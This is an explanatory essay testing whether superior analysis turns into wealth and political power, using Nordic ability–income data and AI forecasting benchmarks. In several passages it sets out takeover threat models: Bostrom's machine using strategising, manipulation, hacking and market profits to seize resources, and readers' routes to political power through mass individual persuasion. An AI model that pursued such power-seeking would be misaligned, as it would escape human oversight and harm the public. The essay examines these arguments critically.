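# Whether better analysis brings economic and political power

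## The claim that better analysis brings power

The claim is that whoever draws more accurate conclusions than others can use that ability to gain wealth, and can use the wealth or the insight to influence what governments do. Hedge funds, consultancies and policy advisers sell their services on some version of this claim. It matters more in writing about artificial intelligence, because several arguments about the dangers of advanced machines depend on it. In these arguments, a machine that starts without money, political office or an army would use superior thinking to get them.

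### Bostrom's list of abilities

The best-known statement of this claim is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that greatly exceed human cognitive performance. Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers", which *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) lists as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a machine can use strategising to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and economic productivity to make money that it can spend on taking over the world. *Superintelligence Safety*, by the computer scientists Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), retells Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only task is to make paper clips. In this version, the machine may begin by predicting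 the stock market to raise money.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Hardly anyone would dispute that a machine more productive than everybody else put together would be rich. But his list does not settle whether a smaller lead also brings power, such as the lead a firm or a machine might have over rivals with good machines of their own.

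Critics and expositors have noticed that going from intelligence to power is a separate step in the argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, states this step as its own premise, that the machine has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. The premise relies heavily on the machine having physical means as well as cognitive ones. Benthall makes the step his first proposition, accepts it provisionally, and spends his paper on whether a machine could rapidly improve its own intelligence.

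People usually support this claim with the history of the human species. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers the question of where a machine would get money by pointing out that early humans had none either and the species invented it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire others. This history is decent evidence that enough intelligence, suitably organised, can transform a planet, but it is much weaker evidence about how much power one analyst among many could gain. As *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes, human cognitive abilities confer their power collectively, and they do so in the context of inherited culture and technology. The species also did not have to enter an economy that somebody else already owned, as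 any newcomer does today. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts the argument even at the level of species. He points out that the larger growth in brains before humans brought no comparable gain in power, so a machine's advantage over people might be like an elephant's over a mouse.

### Five premises

The claim depends on five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true. In the table, "principal" means the person or organisation that a human or machine analyst acts for.

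| | Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines will analyse better than people. | What changes when the analyst is a machine |
| 2 | Better analysis gives better decisions. | How far better analysis improves decisions |
| 3 | The gain goes to the analyst or its principal. | Competition and the falling price of analysis; Capital, other assets and who keeps the gain; Privileged information; Professional networks and trust |
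| 4 | Whoever holds the gain can reinvest it, and it grows. | Competition and the falling price of analysis; Capital, other assets and who keeps the gain |
| 5 | Wealth or insight changes political decisions. | Relations with regulators and governments; From advice and money to political influence |
| 2–5 | The same chain, with people as the analysts. | Intelligence, income and office among people |

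Barak and Edelman challenge premise 2, though it looks the safest. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they go through Bostrom's list and object that strategic skill brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. A good decision also brings no gain until it is carried out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they are put into practice. The people who control those stages may want payment.

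Premise 3 allows either the machine or its principal to control the proceeds, and evidence for one case is not necessarily evidence for the other. If a bank's trading model makes money, the bank becomes richer, not the model. Bostrom's scenario requires the machine itself to end up in control of the proceeds, whereas the worry that AI companies will become too powerful requires only that the principal keep them.

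*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a clear recent statement of premise 4. It argues that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. A forum post, *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, is more cautious. It accepts that a sufficiently large lead in intelligence could produce sudden jumps in power, but holds that in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. This can be written as dP/dt = rP, where P is a party's power and r its rate of growth. At the same r, a party with twice as much power gains twice as much. Skill can raise r, but a party with no power gains none unless its skill first gets it some power to begin with. On this model, reinvestment could work exactly as premise 4 requires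 and still mostly favour those who were powerful before any analysis began.

Readers of *Superintelligence 8* briefly argued about premise 5. One imagined a stock-trading machine that accumulated trillions of dollars and gave the people who controlled it significant power. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance by a single actor. Neither offered evidence, but the disagreement is substantive because a fortune made under one set of rules depends on public authorities not changing those rules.

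### Why intelligence cannot mean success

One definition of intelligence can make all this argument seem unnecessary. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a concept that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and disembodied programs. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gives their informal definition as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places it among the definitions closest to consensus. If intelligence means this, a superintelligent machine achieves its goals by definition, including goals of gaining money and influence.

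If better analysis means a greater ability to achieve one's goals, the claim is true by definition. It means only that people who are better able to achieve goals such as wealth and office are better able to achieve wealth and office. No fact about trading or lobbying could count against it, so we can learn nothing about either from it. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists the ability "to succeed or profit" with respect to a goal among the features it draws from older definitions, so profit was already part of the concept. Patel (2026) makes the same criticism in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

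The uncertainty has moved into premise 1. Intelligence is now defined to include getting rich among competing traders and getting one's way with a ministry, so a machine's results in mathematics or programming would no longer be enough to show that it was intelligent. It would have to be seen succeeding with traders and ministries. An argument changes the subject if it measures intelligence by test results at the beginning but uses the word for general success by the end.

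Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is not quite a definition of power, because it concerns success across a wide range of environments. An heir who prospers only in the house he inherited earns little credit under it. This is a good reason to keep the definition for its original purpose. But an analyst has to succeed in one particular environment, already full of owners, laws and offices, and the dispute is over how much of that success comes from the analyst and how much from the analyst's place in it. Legg and Hutter note a related problem, that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. They also quote a narrower definition of intelligence, as only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals, which fits the claim much better.

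MIRI is right that charisma resides in the brain too, but this does not show that better analysis brings power, because charm may earn money where forecasting does not. Calling both "intelligence" makes it hard to tell which one earned the money.

### The terms

*Analytical skill* means the ability to draw more accurate conclusions than others from the same information. Someone who works out from a company's published accounts that it will miss a loan payment shows analytical skill. The accounts are *public information*, which means facts anyone may lawfully obtain, however hard they are to interpret. *Privileged information* means facts available only through a position, an office or a confidential relationship. The company's finance director, who has read a letter from the bank, has privileged information and may therefore know more about whether the company will miss the payment, even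 if the director is a poor analyst.

Benthall uses a statistical model to reach nearly the same division between skill and access. In the model, a forecaster can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. A forecaster cannot be more accurate than a perfect calculation or faster than the hardware allows, and reasoning cannot improve the assumptions made before seeing any data. Collecting data requires interacting with the world, which reasoning cannot replace, so skill and access need to be treated separately. The limits on accuracy and speed may be far off, so the model does not show that greater skill soon stops helping.

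*Value capture* is the share of a gain that a given party keeps. The forum post *Three Notions of “Power”* gives the example of Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who in 1774 infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them from smallpox, twenty years before Edward Jenner made the technique famous. The insight was enormously valuable to the world, but Jesty gained only his family's immunity. He made no fortune from it because there was no market for immunisation and most people could not tell a real method from the many fakes. A *complementary asset* is anything an analyst needs besides the analysis to profit from it, such as capital, data, customers or a licence. Even confident forecasts of machine power include such an asset. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of AI chips available to run them.

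In economics, *rent* is income above what is needed to keep a person or asset in its present use. An analyst who would stay in her job for as little as $100,000 but earns $150,000 receives $50,000 of rent. In finance, *alpha* is investment return above what equally risky investments ordinarily earn. A fund that returns 9% when equally risky investments return 7% has an alpha of two percentage points.

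*Economic power* means control over resources large enough to affect prices, terms or other people's choices. *Political power* is the ability to change what a government or other public authority decides. One does not always bring the other. *Three Notions of “Power”* describes how Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, commanded the submission of foreign envoys but often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. The post calls this kind of power dominance. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, presumably became very rich when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, but he had only 13 employees to give orders to. The post calls his kind of power bargaining power. Political power as defined here is somewhat broader than dominance, because an adviser who changes a minister's mind has it even if nobody obeys the adviser. A *political connection* is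 a personal or organisational tie to someone who makes or applies public decisions.

### A one-dollar contract

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not, and it trades at $0.50. An analyst studies the public information and correctly puts the chance at 70%. Each contract is worth $0.70 on average, so her expected gain on the first one she buys is $0.20. If the price stayed at $0.50, her expected gain on 10,000 contracts would be $2,000, but her own buying raises the price. If it rises steadily from $0.50 to $0.70 while she buys 10,000 contracts, she pays $0.60 on average, or $6,000 in all, for an expected payout of $7,000. Her expected gain is $1,000, which is the most she can expect to make because any contract bought above $0.70 costs more than it is worth.

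Being certain that the chance is 70% does not improve her odds. If she is right, she still makes $4,000 seven times in ten and loses $6,000 three times in ten. Even with $6 million in the bank, she should stop at 10,000 contracts, because $6,000 is the strategy's *capacity*, the amount of money it can use before its own trades remove its profit. With only $600, she could buy about 1,170 contracts, and her expected gain would fall to about $220.

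If she works for a fund, the $1,000 belongs to the fund, and her share depends on her employment contract. Anyone can also get her estimate for free by looking at the new price of $0.70. If she finds ten such opportunities a year, she can expect $10,000 a year, but her gains do not compound, because being richer does not make next year's opportunities bigger. For premise 4 to hold, there would have to be ever more mispriced contracts, or ever larger markets in which to buy them.

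If somebody else already knows that the event will happen, and the price responds to buying as before, that person can keep buying until the price reaches $1. This takes 25,000 contracts at an average of $0.75 and yields a certain profit of $6,250. The analyst may then lose money as well as miss a profit. In the extreme case, the insider buys all the cheap contracts before she can whenever the event is going to happen, and sells to her whenever it is not. Unless she takes the seller's willingness to sell as a warning, she buys only losing contracts, and her expected gain of $1,000 becomes an expected loss of $1,800 (a 30% chance of losing $6,000), even though she has read the public information well.

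The owner of the exchange doesn't need an opinion about the event. With a fee of two cents a contract, the analyst would stop buying at a price of $0.68, after 9,000 contracts. She would then expect to gain $810, and the owner would collect $180 from her whatever happened. The owner could also cap each trader's holding. A cap of 1,000 contracts, without the fee, would cut her expected gain to $190. The owner may well also write the rules for deciding whether the event has occurred.

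Last, suppose the event is a public decision that one official can make or refuse to make. If no law or scruple prevented it, the official could buy the same 10,000 contracts, decide accordingly and collect a guaranteed $4,000. The official could also ignore the market and use the decision for some other purpose. The analyst's 70% was only an estimate of what the official would do. She earns her $1,000 by estimating it well, but she has no say in the decision.

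## Intelligence, income and office among people

People differ in analytical skill, so the claim that better analysis brings power can be checked against who gets rich and who gets elected. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, thinks the human record counts against it. In a May 2026 essay, he points out that if intelligence meant success at one's goals, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it instead means skill with abstract concepts, he argues, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since "The physicists are not running the world." He adds that extreme power may be correlated even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. Patel argues that power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. He considers Donald Trump powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate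 and that government gives its president a lot of authority.

He gives no figures. Sweden, Finland and Norway have unusually good data, because their armies tested most young men for decades and researchers can match the scores to later earnings and occupations. The men took the tests at around 18, so their careers cannot have raised their scores. But the tests are only a proxy for analytical skill. They measure teenagers' abilities, such as reasoning, vocabulary and spatial ability, which may differ a good deal from an adult's ability to judge a company or an election.

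### Politicians, doctors and chief executives

Dal Bó and others (2017) compared the army test scores of Swedish men in several elite occupations, and Barak and Edelman reprint part of the comparison. The army scored the test from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread, and a man one standard deviation above average outscores about 84% of the others.

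| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
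| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors scored half a standard deviation higher than members of parliament and earned a fifth less. Barak and Edelman note that jobs that involve deciding for more people over longer periods pay better, though they are apparently less demanding intellectually. They conclude that societies and firms do not choose the cleverest people to lead them. Patel makes the same point about physicists.

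Chief executives score lower than doctors, but their scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.7. The comparison among executives seems more relevant to the claim, because most doctors never tried to run a company. Even a typical member of parliament outscored roughly three quarters of Swedish men.

The most detailed evidence is on chief executives. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses records on 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Besides the test scores, the records include each man's height and a psychologist's rating of his character, based on an interview. The paper calls this character measure noncognitive ability. Psychologists gave higher ratings to conscripts who were willing to take responsibility, persistent, emotionally stable and outgoing.

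The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) scored in the top 17% of the population on the cognitive test. Fewer than one in five were in the top 5%. The character rating was the best predictor of who would become a chief executive, followed by the cognitive test and then height, so Patel's remark about height does not hold for Swedish companies. His emphasis on trust fits the evidence better, because chief executives differed from doctors, lawyers and engineers mainly in their character ratings, which presumably reflect some qualities that make people willing to follow someone.

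These numbers imply a large advantage for the highest scorers, although they can look like evidence that intelligence hardly matters. According to Adams and colleagues, 17% of large-company chief executives came from the top 4% of men on the cognitive test, and 83% came from the other 96% of men. A man in the top 4% was therefore about five times as likely as other men to run a large company, though his chance was still tiny because there are so few large companies.

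High scores alone did not make someone a large-company chief executive. Managers who had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive, but did not get such a post in those seven years, outnumbered the chief executives by more than a hundred to one. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received. Adams and colleagues conclude that favourable traits appear necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be too strong, since half of these executives scored below the median by definition, and some relatives of founding families ran companies despite distinctly lower scores. Adams and colleagues suggest that such heirs may make up for lower scores with connections and an early introduction to business (see the section on professional networks).

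Pay in finance is even harder to explain by ability. Adams and colleagues found that finance professionals earned more on average than doctors, lawyers or engineers, although their scores were not particularly high. In *Since You’re So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) used Swedish records to study why financial wages had risen so much. They found no improvement in the talent of finance workers, either on average or at the top, and a higher return to talent could not explain the rise. They concluded that finance workers were capturing more rent. Analysis may still be valuable in finance, since the workers may have been skilled all along, but a rise in their income is poor evidence of a rise in their skill.

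### Ability among the highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that cognitive ability among Swedish men rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. The sample was 59,387 Swedish-born men with eleven years of earnings centred on the age of 40, according to the method quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023). Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

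Luck could produce such a plateau even if skill helped everyone. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu (2012) in which workers of differing skill make repeated attempts at something, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled workers succeed often anyway, so an early success adds little to their results. Moderately skilled workers gain more from it, and there are many more of them. If early success matters enough, lucky workers of moderate skill become so common at the very top that average skill is lower there than slightly further down. This resembles the idea that power grows in proportion to the power one already has, except that here the starting advantage comes from luck.

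The plateau may not exist outside Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish records, covering 336,000 men in the strictest version. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked very similar for the lower 90% of earners, but above that the Swedish curve went flat while the Finnish one became steeper. In the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest possible score, whereas in Sweden the share of men with that score fell steeply among the top 3%. The Finnish data replaced the very highest wages with a lower common figure, but this would tend to hide a steep rise at the top rather than create one.

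Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then added Norway in *Steeper at the Top*, using records on more than 350,000 men in each country. The abstract, which Cowen (2024) quotes in *IQ matters more at the very top* on his blog Marginal Revolution, reports that the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. Some high-scoring men had very low earnings, but the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners. This is better evidence than the data on chief executives that some ability is close to a requirement for a very high income, though many able men did not earn one.

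Nobody has explained why Sweden differs, and Terviö calls the reason a mystery. He suggests that the countries may separate earnings from capital income differently, which would matter most for people at the top, or that some future high earners in Sweden may have made little effort on the test. The first possibility complicates any argument about economic power, because control over resources often comes from owning them, and these curves cover only income from work.

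The findings differ on how steeply test scores rise with income among the highest earners, but those earners' average scores are much the same in all three countries. Even in Finland, where scores rise steeply, the average man in the top 1% of earners scored at about the 80th percentile, so about one in five of the men tested did better.

### What a modest correlation can show

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no straight-line relation to 1 for a perfect one. If ability and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4, each standard deviation above the mean in power goes with an average of 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The most powerful 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in power, so they average about 1.1 above it in ability. The Nordic studies found roughly this for income.

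The most powerful person in a country of 100 million is about 5.6 standard deviations above average in power. If power and ability have a correlation of 0.4, we should expect this person to be about 2.2 standard deviations above average in ability, and more than a million compatriots to be cleverer. Even at a correlation of 0.8, which would be enormous, we should expect about 350 people to be cleverer. So Patel is right that the most powerful people are not the best abstract reasoners, but this would be true whether intelligence mattered a little or a lot. His observation refutes only the view that intelligence is all that matters. The numbers for whole populations are more informative, and they suggest that intelligence matters moderately. A correlation of 0.4 means that differences in ability account for 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in the outcome.

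Such a correlation can understate the effect of intelligence. Suppose a company promotes anyone whose test score and character rating, each out of 9, add up to at least 14. A candidate who scores 5 on the test needs a 9 for character, while one who scores 9 needs only a 5. Among the people promoted, those with higher test scores will tend to have lower character ratings, so the test may seem to predict very little about who does well afterwards, even though it counted for half of every promotion decision. This may be partly why Adams and colleagues found that traits explained little of the difference in pay between chief executives.

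Estimates of the reward for intelligence can also be too high. In the Finnish data, cognitive and noncognitive scores had a correlation of 0.41, so some of the apparent reward for intelligence may be a reward for character. Some may also be due to family, since a family whose genes and upbringing raise its sons' scores may also give them money and introductions. An analysis of twins, which Adams and colleagues cite, attributed between 66% and 93% of the variation in the Swedish traits to genes and surroundings that brothers share.

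Some able people want things other than power. Terviö cites a finding by Aghion and colleagues that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score in spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. A man who spends his career on patents will not become a minister, even if he would have been a good one. The human record therefore shows how much power able people have obtained, whereas the worry about machines is how much they could obtain if they tried. But preferences can hardly explain everything, because the hundred managers for every large-company chief executive had already chosen business, and it would be odd if none of them had wanted the top job.

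Finally, the Swedish test doesn't distinguish the people Patel has in mind from other high scorers. Its highest score, 9, covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, which is about 4% of men. A competent engineer and a future Nobel laureate in physics could both get a 9. The Swedish averages are useful for comparing fairly clever men with average ones, but they provide almost no information about exceptional ability.

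### Individuals and nations

Patel thinks intelligence has a much larger effect on groups than on individuals. He relies on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, whereas a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. The proposed reason is that a person's intelligence also benefits others, because smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can coordinate projects as large as building space shuttles. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, acquired an empire.

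If Jones is right, better thinking would create large gains, which supports part of the claim. But most of those gains would go to people other than the thinker, as they did with Jesty's use of cowpox. That would weaken Premise 3, which requires the gains to stay with the analyst or its principal.

A strong correlation between average ability and average income across nations does not establish a spillover, in which one person's intelligence raises other people's incomes. If ability raises each person's income slightly, luck decides the rest, and countries are otherwise alike, the correlation between ability and income within each country will be low. Across countries, average ability and average income will still correlate almost perfectly, because good and bad luck cancel out over millions of people. Showing a spillover would require finding that an extra point of average ability goes with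 a larger rise in income than an extra point does for one person, and then ruling out other causes.

Wealth may also raise test scores, because rich countries can afford better schools, food and medicine. National averages do change over time. The Finnish army kept the same boundaries between its nine test grades for years, and conscripts' average grade rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 just before the army reset the boundaries in 1996. This is a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations in roughly thirteen years of births, so a country's score can be partly a result of its development. The Finnish figures come from testing most young men, but many countries have never tested so widely, and critics of international IQ comparisons object that some national averages rest on small or unrepresentative samples.

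Barak and Edelman reach a conclusion like Patel's without using national scores. In their view, individual intelligence has not been the limit on human achievement since language developed. Newton could do more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, even if he was no cleverer. This argument avoids the problems with the IQ data, but it also makes the gain depend less on intelligence and more on accumulated knowledge.

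Patel infers that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and that a single machine outthinking everyone is less likely. A reader on Patel's blog doubted that there is much difference, writing that Amazon beats its competitors because, as an organisation, it thinks very hard about supply chains, stock and land. That is fair, but Amazon also benefits from owning the warehouses and having customers who already have accounts.

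### Beyond the human range

Several readers objected that none of this evidence applies to a superintelligent machine. They argued that all humans have similar brains, so the differences between people are small and people have to rely on each other. A machine might be so far outside the human range that the right comparison is between humans and lions, and studying whether the cleverest lion leads its pride would not show how much power humans have over lions.

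This is a good reason not to treat a correlation among Swedish conscripts as a limit on machines. But it is not a reason to expect machines to be powerful, because data from within the human range cannot be extended beyond it without some idea of what produces the correlation. Sweden and Finland, for example, are neighbours with similar tests, and their curves are nearly the same for nine tenths of earners. Yet extending the Swedish curve to higher incomes would suggest that average ability stays level or falls, while extending the Finnish curve would suggest that it keeps rising.

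People control lions with weapons, fences and vehicles, which they developed over many generations and which work without the lion's agreement. A president, however, has power only while officials and voters recognise the presidency. Barak and Edelman doubt that a machine could get much by manipulating people. They point out that a large advantage in intelligence can be little help in talking a child out of a toy, although parents usually get the toy in the end because they are bigger.

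Some of the replies to Patel propose a mechanism. One imagines an election in which only one candidate can speak individually to every voter, a definite advantage that would not depend on superhuman persuasion. Another reader answered that reach grows faster than accountability, because even if a machine can talk to everybody, people still need some way to verify who authorised what it does. A longer reply, to a copy of the essay on a forum, argues that politicians with great authority often have little idea what physics and technology would let them do with it. A machine could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and many copies of it could work together. On this argument, the machine's advantage comes from combining abilities that people rarely have together, so correlations measured in people for each ability separately would understate it.

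Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, and he does not deny that AI can seek power. But companies currently make their systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. A system could program far better than any human and still be unremarkable at winning an official's confidence. One reader objected that the institutions training these systems also deploy them in the economy, defence and government, so the systems may become powerful without having to win anyone over themselves. In that case the institution's existing position turns capability into power, and the institution benefits first.

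## How far better analysis improves decisions

The Nordic records link ability to income and office without measuring anyone's decisions, which are the subject of Premise 2. Critics of the premise accept that better analysis improves some decisions, but they don't expect it to improve the kind that brings power.

### Short and long horizons

Barak and Edelman (2022) compare strategy with weather forecasting. A sophisticated model with plenty of data predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a rule of thumb. For a date several months away, nobody does much better than the seasonal average, which takes hardly any skill to look up. They think predictions about companies and countries follow the same pattern. Predicting events further ahead takes more skill, and more uncertainty remains however skilled the analyst is. Far enough ahead, even the best analyst can only match a simple rule, so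 more skill doesn't help. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions on which elaborate statistics do no better than random guessing, and to work on the questions in between, where effort improves the forecast.

Chaos is one reason forecasts stop being useful beyond a certain point. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, an analyst who halves the error in her starting data gets two more days of useful forecasts. To get twenty more days, she must cut the error to about a thousandth of its original size. Barak and Edelman claim that an economy is similarly sensitive to small disturbances, though not that it is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

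They conclude that machines will gain most in short tasks. They call a task short if somebody can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of stocks for next week. A company's strategy for the next decade is a long task, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Long tasks are also harder to train for. If a machine has a 5% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, it completes 100 steps less than 1% of the time, so it rarely gets the reward it needs to learn from.

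Barak and Edelman's main thought experiment is a competition between two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human can follow this reasoning and check later whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would have a real advantage only if it found strategies that nobody could explain briefly, much as a chess engine may sacrifice its queen for reasons that depend on an enormous number of possible replies. The company would have to follow such a strategy for years without understanding it before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would agree to this. They also see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the world is too unpredictable for long chains of moves and countermoves. They therefore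 expect the all-AI company to have a small advantage, if any.

This argument is persuasive about elaborate plans, but a company can do well for a decade without a ten-year plan. Chess engines usually can't calculate to the end of the game. They win by choosing slightly better moves dozens of times in a row, and a chief executive who made slightly better judgements than her rivals every quarter could build a large lead in the same way. Barak and Edelman could reply that a human with a good AI adviser would make the same judgements. That seems right as long as the human can keep up with the advice and usually takes it.

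One reader of the essay also objected that a machine needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. Another doubted the way they divide jobs by time horizon. Scientists sometimes follow programmes that take decades, such as Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman later completed, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter. If this objection is right, the modest test scores of Swedish chief executives are weak evidence about long-range work.

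Forecasting skill still helps a great deal ten months ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting events. They could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Hardly anyone has tested whether skill helps with forecasts ten years ahead.

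Even where long-range forecasting skill exists, it is harder to profit from than short-range skill. Huang and You (2026) point out that an investor with private information about next quarter's earnings can profit quickly and at fairly low risk, while one with a two-year forecast has to hold the shares through many unpredictable shocks. They argue that if AI makes short-term information easier to process, fund managers have a reason to neglect long-term analysis.

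### Machine forecasters and human experts

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that some forecasting error is irreducible because events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to this limit when they forecast events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They are unsure how much to allow for well-known human faults such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that evidence has falsified or soon will.

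The best-known test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that nobody can answer yet. It has used Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. It expected AI systems to match superforecasters in late 2026.

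AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Cassi's 41% of the time, and gaps as large as those of the other two companies about 15% of the time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the AI systems keep improving while the human results they are compared with stay the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute also accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a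 new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

AI systems have also done well against live opponents. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times notes that the cup does not necessarily attract the world's best forecasters and that its questions cover only four months. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

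None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor yet. If people are close to the limit, machines should catch up with them and then stop. Their prediction fails only if machines go on to beat expert teams by a clear margin. The way machines caught up suggests that they might. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's agent interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. People may have been close to the limit of what they could find out in the time they had, even if more could be known.

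To make money, a forecaster has to be more accurate than the price, as the analyst who bought the one-dollar contract was. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on prediction-platform questions with the platform's own price or crowd forecast, which the benchmark supplies. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price and would have scored better by copying it. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

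Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, came close to beating the price. Dominus also tests them separately because other people had singled them out beforehand, and in those tests both beat the price by more than luck would often produce. Testing Cassi's system separately is a little generous, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on the same benchmark.

Some developers have made money on prediction markets. According to Hindustan Times, the start-up FutureSearch began with $100,000 on Kalshi and had gained 6% since June. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The money doubled almost sixteen times, so the developer must have repeatedly risked a large share of it. The return was also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and a result picked because it is exceptional is a poor guide to what the same system would earn for its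 next user.

### The forecasts that decisions need

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a finance minister deciding whether to raise a tax needs to know what will happen if she raises it and if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional questions like hers when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

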